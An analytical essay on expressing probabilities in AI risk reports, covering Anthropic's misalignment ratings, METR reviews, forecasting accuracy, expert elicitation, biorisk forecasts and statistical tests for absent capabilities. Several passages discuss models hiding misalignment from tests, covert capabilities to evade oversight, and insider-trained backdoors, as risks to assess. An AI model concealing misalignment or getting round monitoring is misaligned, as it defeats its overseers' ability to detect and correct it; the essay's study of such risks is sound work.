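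In January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with printing percentages in two of its main report series, yet nearly forty years later the US directive still relied on words. In Irwin and Mandel's study, analysts were about equally split between preferring words and preferring numbers, while most non-experts preferred numbers. Most people in both groups considered numbers more informative. The official scales are a compromise with a drawback, since rounding forecasts into a few bands made them less accurate in a large forecasting tournament.

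### Words in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report makes its case on misalignment almost entirely with such words. It calls severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely". It also rates models "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to get round the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If a model were misaligned throughout its behaviour, the report says, catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It rates mitigation "likely" for misalignment that is already known or that appears only in particular circumstances.

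The report's definitions section carefully defines the nouns and adjectives in these claims. For instance, misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs across such a broad range of inputs that it should show up in training or testing. Mowshowitz went through the definitions one by one, and his summary includes none for likelihood words such as "unlikely". He also doubts that "very low", "low" or "medium" risk has a strict definition, so he calls the conclusion "vibey".

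None of the three official scales includes "somewhat unlikely" or "somewhat likely", though a reader might guess that these phrases mean probabilities nearer to 50% than "unlikely" and "likely" do. "Low risk" is even harder to define, because a definition has to specify an amount of harm as well as a probability.

An earlier attempt to define "very low" risk relied on the word "significant", which also needs a definition. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the explanation that the models do not pose "a significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to catastrophe.

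Anthropic's ratings since then form a short series.

| Models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

The second rating comes from Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with it and separately explained the basis for METR's own confidence. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" but added a clause saying outright that the risk had risen. Anyone who recorded only the rating for each model would have missed an increase that made Anthropic want to speed up its work on mitigations.

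### From "very low" to "low"

The level did change in August, but for a different reason. According to Mowshowitz's account of the report, Anthropic argued that its claims likely still supported "very low" but chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. The main cause was the recent cybersecurity incidents, which Anthropic had not noticed at the time.

Anthropic seems at first to have used a scale of likelihood here to report a change in confidence. Under the US directive, it would have written "very low" again and added that its confidence had fallen. Anthropic came closer to this for automated research. It rated the risk as low and said separately that it was less confident than in previous reports, according to a news story carried by the brokerage site Webull.

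But when a probability is close to zero, lower confidence usually raises the probability too, since there is far more room for error above it than below. Suppose an evaluator thinks that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if her safety argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. If she is 98% sure of the argument, the overall chance is

$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.02 \times 5\% \approx 0.2\%.$$

Then an incident shows that her monitoring missed something, and she becomes only 80% sure. The overall chance rises to about 1.1%, more than five times as high, although she hasn't changed her mind about what happens if the argument is sound. (All of these numbers are invented.)

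Anthropic could therefore justify a higher rating even though its argument was the same. The most natural reading is that its confidence in the argument fell and its estimate of the overall risk rose as a result. The word "low" doesn't show how much either changed. A fuller statement would give the risk if the argument holds, the chance that it fails, and the risk if it does. Those figures would be rough, but others could dispute each one separately.

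One of the eight claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor that an insider trains into a model, as "low". Mowshowitz argues that the overall rating therefore couldn't have been below "low", whatever the other claims showed, because the total risk can't be smaller than the risk from one source. He also notes that a later passage revises the February risk from "very low" to "low". If that revision applies to misalignment, the August rating corrects an earlier mistake, and the risk may not have risen between the two reports.

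Headlines convey little of this detail. Axios reported that Anthropic "sees AI risks rising", which is a fair reading of a move from "very low" to "low", but readers can't tell from it whether the company had found new danger or lost confidence in its own checks. New danger is a reason to restrict the model, while poor checks are a reason to improve the monitoring and assess the risk again.

### What METR's October review adds

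METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's earlier reports on sabotage, published its review of the misalignment section in October. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but accepted that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote the review, call it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced a programme giving independent evaluators more access, and they expect different terms in future. After hearing from Anthropic, they made minor wording changes but left their conclusions unchanged.

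A reviewer who sees only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it presents, but has little chance of discovering evidence it omits. Anthropic and the reviewers could also agree that a risk is "low" even if Anthropic had in mind a chance of one in 10,000 and the reviewers one in 200. Kent's colleagues did the same in 1951, when they agreed on a sentence but had different odds in mind.

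Apparent disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Mowshowitz finds the arguments weaker than he expected and is inclined to call the risk "medium". He may think catastrophe is ten times as likely as Anthropic thinks it is, or he may agree on the probability but have a stricter standard for "low" when the harm is so great. More evidence could settle the first disagreement, but the second is about how much risk people should accept. If both sides gave numbers, readers could tell which disagreement it is.

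In discussing automated research, Anthropic's report explains that the probabilities are hard to assess and that its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood. The lack of consensus is a good reason not to publish a single figure, but the company could still publish the range of their estimates. The planner in 1951 would have learned much more from "Our estimates ranged from 20% to 80%" than he did from "serious possibility", including that he shouldn't rely on the estimate.

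### Joining uncertain claims together

Vagueness grows when an argument needs several uncertain claims. Suppose that a model is safe to release only if three claims are all true, that they are independent, and that each is "likely" in the US sense, between 55% and 80%. The probability that all three are true is between

$$0.55^3 \approx 17\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.80^3 \approx 51\%.$$

Three "likely" claims can thus lead to a conclusion anywhere from "very unlikely" to a "roughly even chance". Someone who reads the argument quickly will probably think the conclusion is likely too. Stronger words help less than one might hope. If eight independent claims are each "very likely" (80% to 95%), the probability that all of them hold is between 17% and 66%.

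Claims about one AI system are seldom independent, and words such as "likely" don't show how the claims are related. If each of the three "likely" claims has an 80% chance of being true, the probability that all three are true could be as high as 80% if they are always true or false together, or as low as 40% if no two are ever false together. If each has a 55% chance, the probability could be as low as zero.

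Anthropic's argument has a more complicated structure than a chain. It divides the risk into misalignment that is already known, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown misalignment that depends on context. For each kind, it multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_i p_i \times h_i \times u_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, $h_i$ the expected harm if it does, and $u_i$ the share of that harm that nothing prevents. The formula is sound as bookkeeping, but the report fills it with words.

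For unknown pervasive misalignment, $p$ is "very unlikely", and the harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One can put numbers from the official scales into the formula by treating "somewhat likely" as "likely" and, more crudely, the chance of mitigation as the share of harm prevented. On the US scale, $p$ is between 5% and 20% and $u$ between 20% and 45%, so their product is between 1% and 9%. On the IPCC's scale, the product is between zero and about 3%. The product still has to be multiplied by the harm, so it isn't a probability of catastrophe. Even so, a product of 9% could be part of a "very low" risk only if the expected harm were small. Anthropic may well have a much lower probability in mind, but readers can't tell from the published wording.

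The product also depends on how the factors are connected. Mowshowitz objects that pervasive misalignment could exist only if Anthropic had failed to detect it, in which case the company would probably fail to mitigate it too. If he is right, $u$ is close to 100%, and multiplying by it barely lowers the estimated risk.

When several lines of evidence point to the same conclusion, they can make it stronger than any of them would alone. Anthropic's "very unlikely" for pervasive misalignment, as described earlier, combines two arguments for "unlikely" with two for "somewhat unlikely". In an invented calculation of how that could work, an evaluator starts at 50%. Each of the first two arguments would by itself lower her estimate to 30%, and each of the others would lower it to 40%. If all four are independent, she multiplies the odds:

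$$\frac{3}{7} \times \frac{3}{7} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.08,$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 8%. That is "very unlikely" on both the US and the IPCC scales.

The four arguments have a weakness in common, however. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic itself accepts that many of its other claims would fail if models did have strong covert capabilities, since a model that can hide its misalignment would also look safe in tests. Suppose the evaluator gives covert capabilities a 25% chance, which counts as "unlikely" in the US sense, and that the four arguments would then be worthless. Her estimate becomes

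$$0.75 \times 8\% + 0.25 \times 50\% \approx 18\%.$$

That is more than twice as high, and most of it comes from the case where the tests reveal nothing. It would still count as "very unlikely" on the US scale, but not on the IPCC's.

Borrowing one of these scales would therefore give AI risk reports a common vocabulary, but not one that distinguishes small probabilities finely enough. In the earlier example, where missing a dangerous model was 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, the decision depended on whether the chance of danger was above or below 1%. The lowest band on the US scale runs from 1% to 5%, and the British scale uses a single phrase for everything from zero to 5%. Risk reports need separate terms for one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, with the figure printed beside the term each time.

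## Do experts' numerical probabilities carry more information than words?

An expert who writes "25%" instead of "unlikely" implies that she can tell a 25% chance from a 35% one. If she can't, the number is more precise than her judgment, and the word would have been just as informative. Researchers can test this by collecting many forecasts, waiting for the outcomes, and checking whether rounding the forecasts makes them less accurate.

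### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens (0.4 squared) and 0.36 if it doesn't (0.6 squared). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

A single score says little, because a good forecaster can be unlucky. Suppose an expert gives a 25% chance to each of 20 possible cyberattacks, and 5 of them happen. Her average score is

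$$\frac{5 \times 0.75^2 + 15 \times 0.25^2}{20} = 0.1875.$$

If she had written "unlikely" and a reader had taken the middle of the official US band, 32.5%, the average would have been 0.193, or 3% worse. In general, if the true chance is $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first part reflects how unpredictable the event is, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second part is the penalty for stating the wrong number. It is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

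### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran tournaments in which volunteers forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used the results to measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are rounded to coarser scales. The data covered 380 yes-or-no questions and 1,832 people, each of whom had made at least 25 forecasts in a year. The organisers had chosen some people at random to work in teams, and some to receive an hour of training in probability. Each year they named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters".

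Everyone in the tournament gave their forecasts as percentages. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and recalculated the Brier scores. They counted a rise in a group's score on a question from 0.160 to 0.200 as a 25% loss. They averaged the losses over questions instead of individual forecasts, because forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

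| Group | Average Brier score before rounding | Loss with the seven US bands | Loss with seven equal bands | Loss with three bands | Loss with two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

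Three bands correspond to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence when people use those words for likelihood, and two bands correspond to phrases such as "we assess that", which convey only that a claim is probably true. Some of the superforecasters' percentage losses look very large because their original scores were so close to zero. Their median losses were much smaller, at 1.7%, 10.2%, 54.7% and 141.7%.

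In the study, the official US scale reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%, though the study is often cited as evidence that numbers are better than words. That scale does well partly because its top and bottom bands are narrow. Coarser scales caused the serious losses, and an AI risk report that chooses among "very low", "low" and "medium" without defining them is closer to those scales.

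The study's method also favoured words, because it assumed that every reader would interpret a phrase as the middle of its intended range. Friedman and colleagues recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro at about 30%. The Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he thought the odds were favourable.

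Friedman and colleagues tested how finely forecasters could usefully divide the probability scale by rounding each person's forecasts into more and more bands until the rounding caused no detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed 11.3 bands. The study's regression implies that an average forecaster outside that group needed about four, although small losses are harder to detect in people who made fewer forecasts. Training and teamwork increased the number of useful bands. Education, numeracy and thinking style made little difference once the analysis accounted for forecasting skill.

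Some of the study's limits matter for AI. The forecasters looked only 76 days ahead on average. They were volunteers rather than professional analysts, and none expressed their probabilities in words, so the study didn't compare people using numbers with people using words. It also covered only future events, whereas an AI evaluator often has to judge something about the present, such as whether a model is hiding a capability. Friedman and colleagues expect it to be easier to make such judgments precisely, but they had no data on them.

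### Why rounding matters most near zero

If an event's true probability is 50%, forecasting 53% adds 0.0009 to an expected Brier score of 0.25, making it less than 0.4% worse. If the true probability is 1%, forecasting 4% adds the same 0.0009 to an expected score of 0.0099, making it 9% worse. The pattern was the same in the tournament, where rounding superforecasters' forecasts into seven equal bands made their scores 86% worse on average in the lowest band (0 to 14%) and 2% worse in the middle band.

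For ordinary forecasters, rounding in the lowest band made scores 3.4% worse on average but slightly improved the median. The improvement was larger, at 7.5%, under a logarithmic score, which penalizes near-certain forecasts much more heavily when they are wrong. Many of these forecasters were evidently overconfident. Of all the forecasts in the data, 19% were exactly 0 or 100%, and rounding these to 7% or 93% prevents a very bad score when they are wrong.

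For catastrophes, small differences between probabilities near zero can mean large differences in expected deaths. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would kill a million people. If its probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of deaths is 1,000. If it is 1 in 25, the expected number is 40,000. An analyst using the US scale would call both probabilities "remote". That band officially starts at 1%, but the scale has no phrase for anything lower, and Friedman and colleagues put even forecasts of zero there. A reader who assumed the band's midpoint of 3% would expect 30,000 deaths in either case, which is 30 times the correct figure in the first and a quarter too low in the second.

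The tournament doesn't show that anyone can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 25. About three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, and even the best forecasters dealt mostly with events that would be settled within months. Outcomes are little help in checking probabilities this small. If the forecasts are annual probabilities, it would take about 75 years without an attack before the record favoured 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 25 by 20 to 1. The small probabilities for which numbers are most useful are therefore also the hardest to check.

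### Obtaining probabilities from a panel

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from experts. The oldest common version is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. As *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes it, experts first give estimates and written reasons independently. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary that includes the reasons for unusual answers, and the experts revise their estimates until they converge. Three rounds typically take three to four months. Later procedures differ mainly in how they handle experts who still disagree.

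The mathematician Roger Cooke's method tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well. The analyst prepares perhaps ten test questions from the experts' field, to which she knows the answers and they don't. For each question, the expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over many questions, the truth should fall in the four resulting intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst measures the mismatch with

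$$2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ are those four ideal shares and $s_i$ are the shares the expert achieved. A chi-squared test turns the result into a calibration score, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose 1 of 10 correct answers falls below one expert's low value, 4 and 5 fall in her two middle intervals, and none exceeds her high value. Her calibration score is 0.68. For a second expert, 2 correct answers fall below the low value and 2 above the high one, with 3 in each middle interval. His score is only 0.10 because his ranges were too narrow. An expert could avoid a low calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the analyst also scores how informative the ranges are and multiplies the two scores. If these two experts are equally informative, the first gets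 nearly seven times the weight when the analyst combines their estimates for the real questions. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff get no weight.

In the Sheffield framework, developed by the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, the group makes the final judgment. A facilitator gives everyone the same summary of the evidence. Each expert privately states a plausible range, a median and quartiles, and the facilitator fits a probability curve to each expert's answers. The experts see the curves, discuss why they differ, and then agree on one curve to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. They don't have to give up their private opinions to do this. The facilitator shows them what the agreed curve implies, such as the chance of an extreme value, and they can adjust it. But a persuasive speaker can have more influence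 than their knowledge warrants, and the procedure has no test questions to reveal this.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts first study the question and answer it alone. They then see one another's answers and discuss them to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, without having to reach a consensus. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically, often with a simple average.

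Whether weighting beats a plain average depends on how one measures success. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the two in 33 studies that had used Cooke's method. They calculated weights from some of the test questions and tried them on the rest. On a combined measure of calibration and informativeness, weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. The weighted answers were about twice as informative but somewhat less well calibrated, a worrying trade-off when the danger is overconfidence. In the forecasting tournament, the winning team also gave more weight to people with good records, but it pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 100% too, so its win doesn't show how much weighting helped. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) also lists weighted averages among the methods that extract good forecasts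 from a crowd.

For tiny probabilities, the type of average can matter more than the weight given to each expert. If three experts say 0.01%, 0.1% and 5%, their mean is 1.7% and their median is 0.1%. Anyone who publishes a panel's figure should therefore say how they combined the answers.

### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, and the institute summarises them in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

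| Scenario | Median expert's annual probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

An official using the US scale would call all four probabilities "remote", although the first increase is fivefold. For an event that kills at least 100,000 people, that increase raises the expected toll from at least 300 deaths a year to at least 1,500. Success on a written test raised the median estimate slightly more than giving half of non-experts the practical ability to make a virus, although the second seems much closer to the danger. The difference may be noise, but readers would not have seen it in a report that called both risks "elevated".

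Most participants expected AI to match the virologists on the test after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

They made the opposite mistake about how much AI models would help people in a laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

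| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four or five novices in each group succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect. But the Wilson interval for the AI group runs from about 2% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' 16%. The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work and did worst, although Parry and colleagues don't regard the comparison as definitive because there were only 17 virologists. They may have done worst because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners.

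The forecasters also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. After they learned the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and 9 raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

A different method gave a result of the same order of magnitude. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgment to estimate the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. The estimate rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The study equates this increase with 12,000 extra deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided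 by 0.85 percentage points). A critic who considers that too high can substitute another figure and recalculate the total.

### From benchmark scores to risk estimates

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has tried to connect test results directly to such estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot that used the IDEA protocol and a scenario in which a criminal group attacks a large company. The researchers asked experts about one step, creating and deploying malware, and told them that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. The experts then saw five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, in order of difficulty. For each, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest its AI model could solve.

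The estimates were 30% to 35% with the models available at the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. These figures come from very few people, since only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood what was asked. The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle, and some felt that the increasing difficulty encouraged them to keep raising their estimates.

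Discussion reduced disagreement within each group but increased it between the two groups. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, three experts in one group began at 55%, 40% and 60% and finished at 60%, 55% and 60%. In the other group, two experts began at 35% and 32% and both finished at 33%. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. The first group thought that a skilled model would greatly help criminals who lacked technical ability. The second thought that tidy puzzles were a poor guide to the messy work of real malware. An evaluator who convened only one group would have seen close agreement and had no reason to suspect that other experts would disagree.

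SaferAI later developed a method for whole attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, choose representative scenarios, divide each into steps and estimate the risk without AI. They then select test results that bear on the steps, ask experts how those results change the estimates, and combine everything. In simplified form,

$$\text{expected annual harm} = N \times a \times (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k) \times D,$$

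where $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ the attempts each makes in a year, $p_1$ to $p_k$ the chances of success at each step and $D$ the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges, which yields a statement such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year".

By the estimates of the pilot's first group, success at the malware step would rise from 25% to 58%. By the second group's, it would rise to 33%. If nothing else changed, expected harm would be multiplied by 2.3 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. More hacking puzzles wouldn't resolve that difference. Murray and Papadatos's team instead recommends tests closer to the real activity, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people.

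Expert panels are slow and expensive, so several researchers have tried replacing the experts with AI models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), SaferAI's study of cyberattacks, used both a panel of experts and a panel of models. A panel of models can estimate hundreds of quantities quickly, and other researchers can rerun it. But repeatable answers may still be wrong. Judge models, for example, have agreed closely with one another on ratings that matched people's ratings poorly.

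### The staff survey behind Anthropic's February report

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from automated research "very low". Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, because the company's models had reached the top scores on most of its tests. In a May review, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

The crucial question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 1% chance had to choose the same answer as one who saw a 45% chance. Even if every employee had chosen it, the result couldn't support a conclusion of "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

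Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 of 16. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic looked for misunderstandings only among people whose answers implied more risk, so it would have missed anyone who misread the question and answered too low.

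The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey began with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher safety level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR recommended neutral wording, more participants and a description of how much each had used the model.

Finer options would not make the employees well calibrated. METR's own research on how AI affects programmers led it to doubt that they were. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Anthropic could check its staff's calibration by asking them to predict results that will soon be known, such as the next model's score on an internal task. It could then give more weight to those who predict well.

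METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied partly on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of an argument that a model cannot assist serious cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component.

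They reached this figure in two ways. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the required confidence is the seventh root of 0.95:

$$0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.993.$$

Another method is to add the doubts. A total doubt of 5%, divided equally among seven components, allows 0.71% for each. This method is more cautious, since the total can't exceed the sum even if the components are related. The total can be much smaller than the sum if one mistake would undermine several components.

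Confidence of 99.3% means being wrong about once in 140 claims. Showing statistically that an assessor is that reliable would take roughly 430 comparable claims that all turned out to be true. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future. A complete safety case also has far more than seven components.

A developer could instead offer two independent arguments, each sufficient to establish the conclusion. About 78% confidence in each gives 95% overall, because the conclusion loses its support only if both fail. But it is hard to find arguments that don't share a weakness. A developer can also make a more modest claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast "no cyber risk" with a claim that the probability of harm above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage. The second claim is easier to support, and an executive can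 see from it how much risk she would be accepting.

### Borrowed authority

Many intelligence professionals object that numbers make guesses look like measurements. Friedman and colleagues quote a leading textbook's warning that numbers can convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". An AI company might publish "0.3%" after a short workshop, and readers might trust it as much as they would an aircraft engine's failure rate. The 99.3% above could be misused in the same way. A developer whose conclusion depends on this figure has an incentive to find assessors who will supply it.

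In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested the objection that numerical probabilities create false certainty, using national security professionals as participants, and found it partly right. People who received numerical probabilities became less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information, so the numbers didn't make them falsely certain. But people who had to produce the numbers themselves became more overconfident, especially if they were poor at the task. Overconfidence among untested experts therefore seems to be a greater danger than readers trusting numbers too much, which is a good argument for test questions and training.

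An older objection is that a unique event, such as the first AI-assisted pandemic, has no probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report the reply that every event is unique in some respects, and that much depends on which events it is compared with. The tournament questions were also about unique events, yet rounding people's numbers destroyed information. Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real", but that coarse scales discard the judgments of the most accurate forecasters.

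The main defence of numbers is that people can score and correct them. Murray, Barrett and their team point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase and annual losses hardly change, the modellers know they have to revise it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, add that people can see when they are approaching a quantitative threshold.

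This defence is much stronger for intermediate steps than for the catastrophe itself. The laboratory trial showed within months that a forecast of 27% was too high, whereas almost any result might have been consistent with a forecast of "meaningful help". The trial did far less to settle the risk of an outbreak. Among the 15 people who had predicted its results best, the median risk estimate before they saw the results was 0.18%, not far from the full group's 0.3%. The middle half of their estimates still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a difference of more than 70 times.

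## How can a verdict be given when the evidence lies close to a threshold?

Experts may disagree about a risk by a factor of 70, but a developer still has to decide whether to release its model, which usually means judging whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the model carries out an attack in a test, that can settle the matter, because it has shown the ability. Failure is much weaker evidence, because the model might succeed on the next attempt or with better tools. A verdict of "below the threshold" therefore depends on how thoroughly the evaluator tested the model.

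### How many failures are enough

Suppose a model makes 10 independent attempts at an attack and fails every time. A model with a true success rate of 26% would do the same in about one test out of 20, so the usual 95% standard can't exclude a rate of 26%. After $n$ failures and no successes, the upper bound on the success rate $p$ comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

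The approximation works well from about 30 attempts. If 300 attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, builds a formal test on this idea. The test starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above a threshold, and accepts a claim of absence only if the results would be improbable under that assumption. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever claims that the model is safe. Most scientific tests start from the opposite assumption, that there is no effect. Under that convention, a developer could fail to find a dangerous capability simply by running a very small test.

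A good test also has high power, meaning that it is likely to clear a model that is below the threshold. For example, if the threshold is a 10% success rate, the test should be likely to clear a model whose true rate is 2%.

| Attempts | Most successes allowed | Chance of clearing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No result is good enough | 0% |
| 29 | 0 | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 88% |

Twenty attempts are too few to clear the model, because even 20 failures leave an upper bound of 14%. With 29 attempts, a single success prevents clearance, and this happens nearly half the time. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The tests were too small to show that the models were harmless, even if they were.

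An evaluator can save attempts by stopping once the evidence is clear. But if she checks an ordinary test after every attempt and stops when the results look good, each check raises the chance of a wrong verdict due to luck. The sequential probability ratio test accounts for these repeated checks. After each attempt, she divides the probability of the results so far at a true success rate of 2% by their probability at 10%. A failure multiplies this ratio by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. A success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, and it takes 19 more failures to make up for that.

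Suppose she accepts a 5% chance of clearing a model at 10% and a 10% chance of failing to clear one at 2%. She then clears the model when the ratio reaches 18, which takes 34 failures in a row, and stops trying to clear it when the ratio falls to about 0.1. She keeps testing while the ratio is between those values. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that this approach needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

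Developers usually test for many capabilities at once, which makes an error more likely. If a model were exactly at the threshold for 20 unrelated capabilities, tests with a 5% error rate would wrongly clear at least one of them 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 20, so each capability needs 57 clean attempts instead of 29. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a correction based on Simes's work, which is less strict when several results are strong.

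A developer needs to correct for multiple tests if it publishes a list of the capabilities its model lacks, because any entry could be wrong. It doesn't need this correction if it claims only that the model lacks all 20, because a model with any of them could pass overall only by passing the test for a capability it has. But requiring a pass on every test makes it hard for a safe model to qualify: one with a true success rate of 2% on every capability would pass all 20 of the 61-attempt tests only about 7% of the time.

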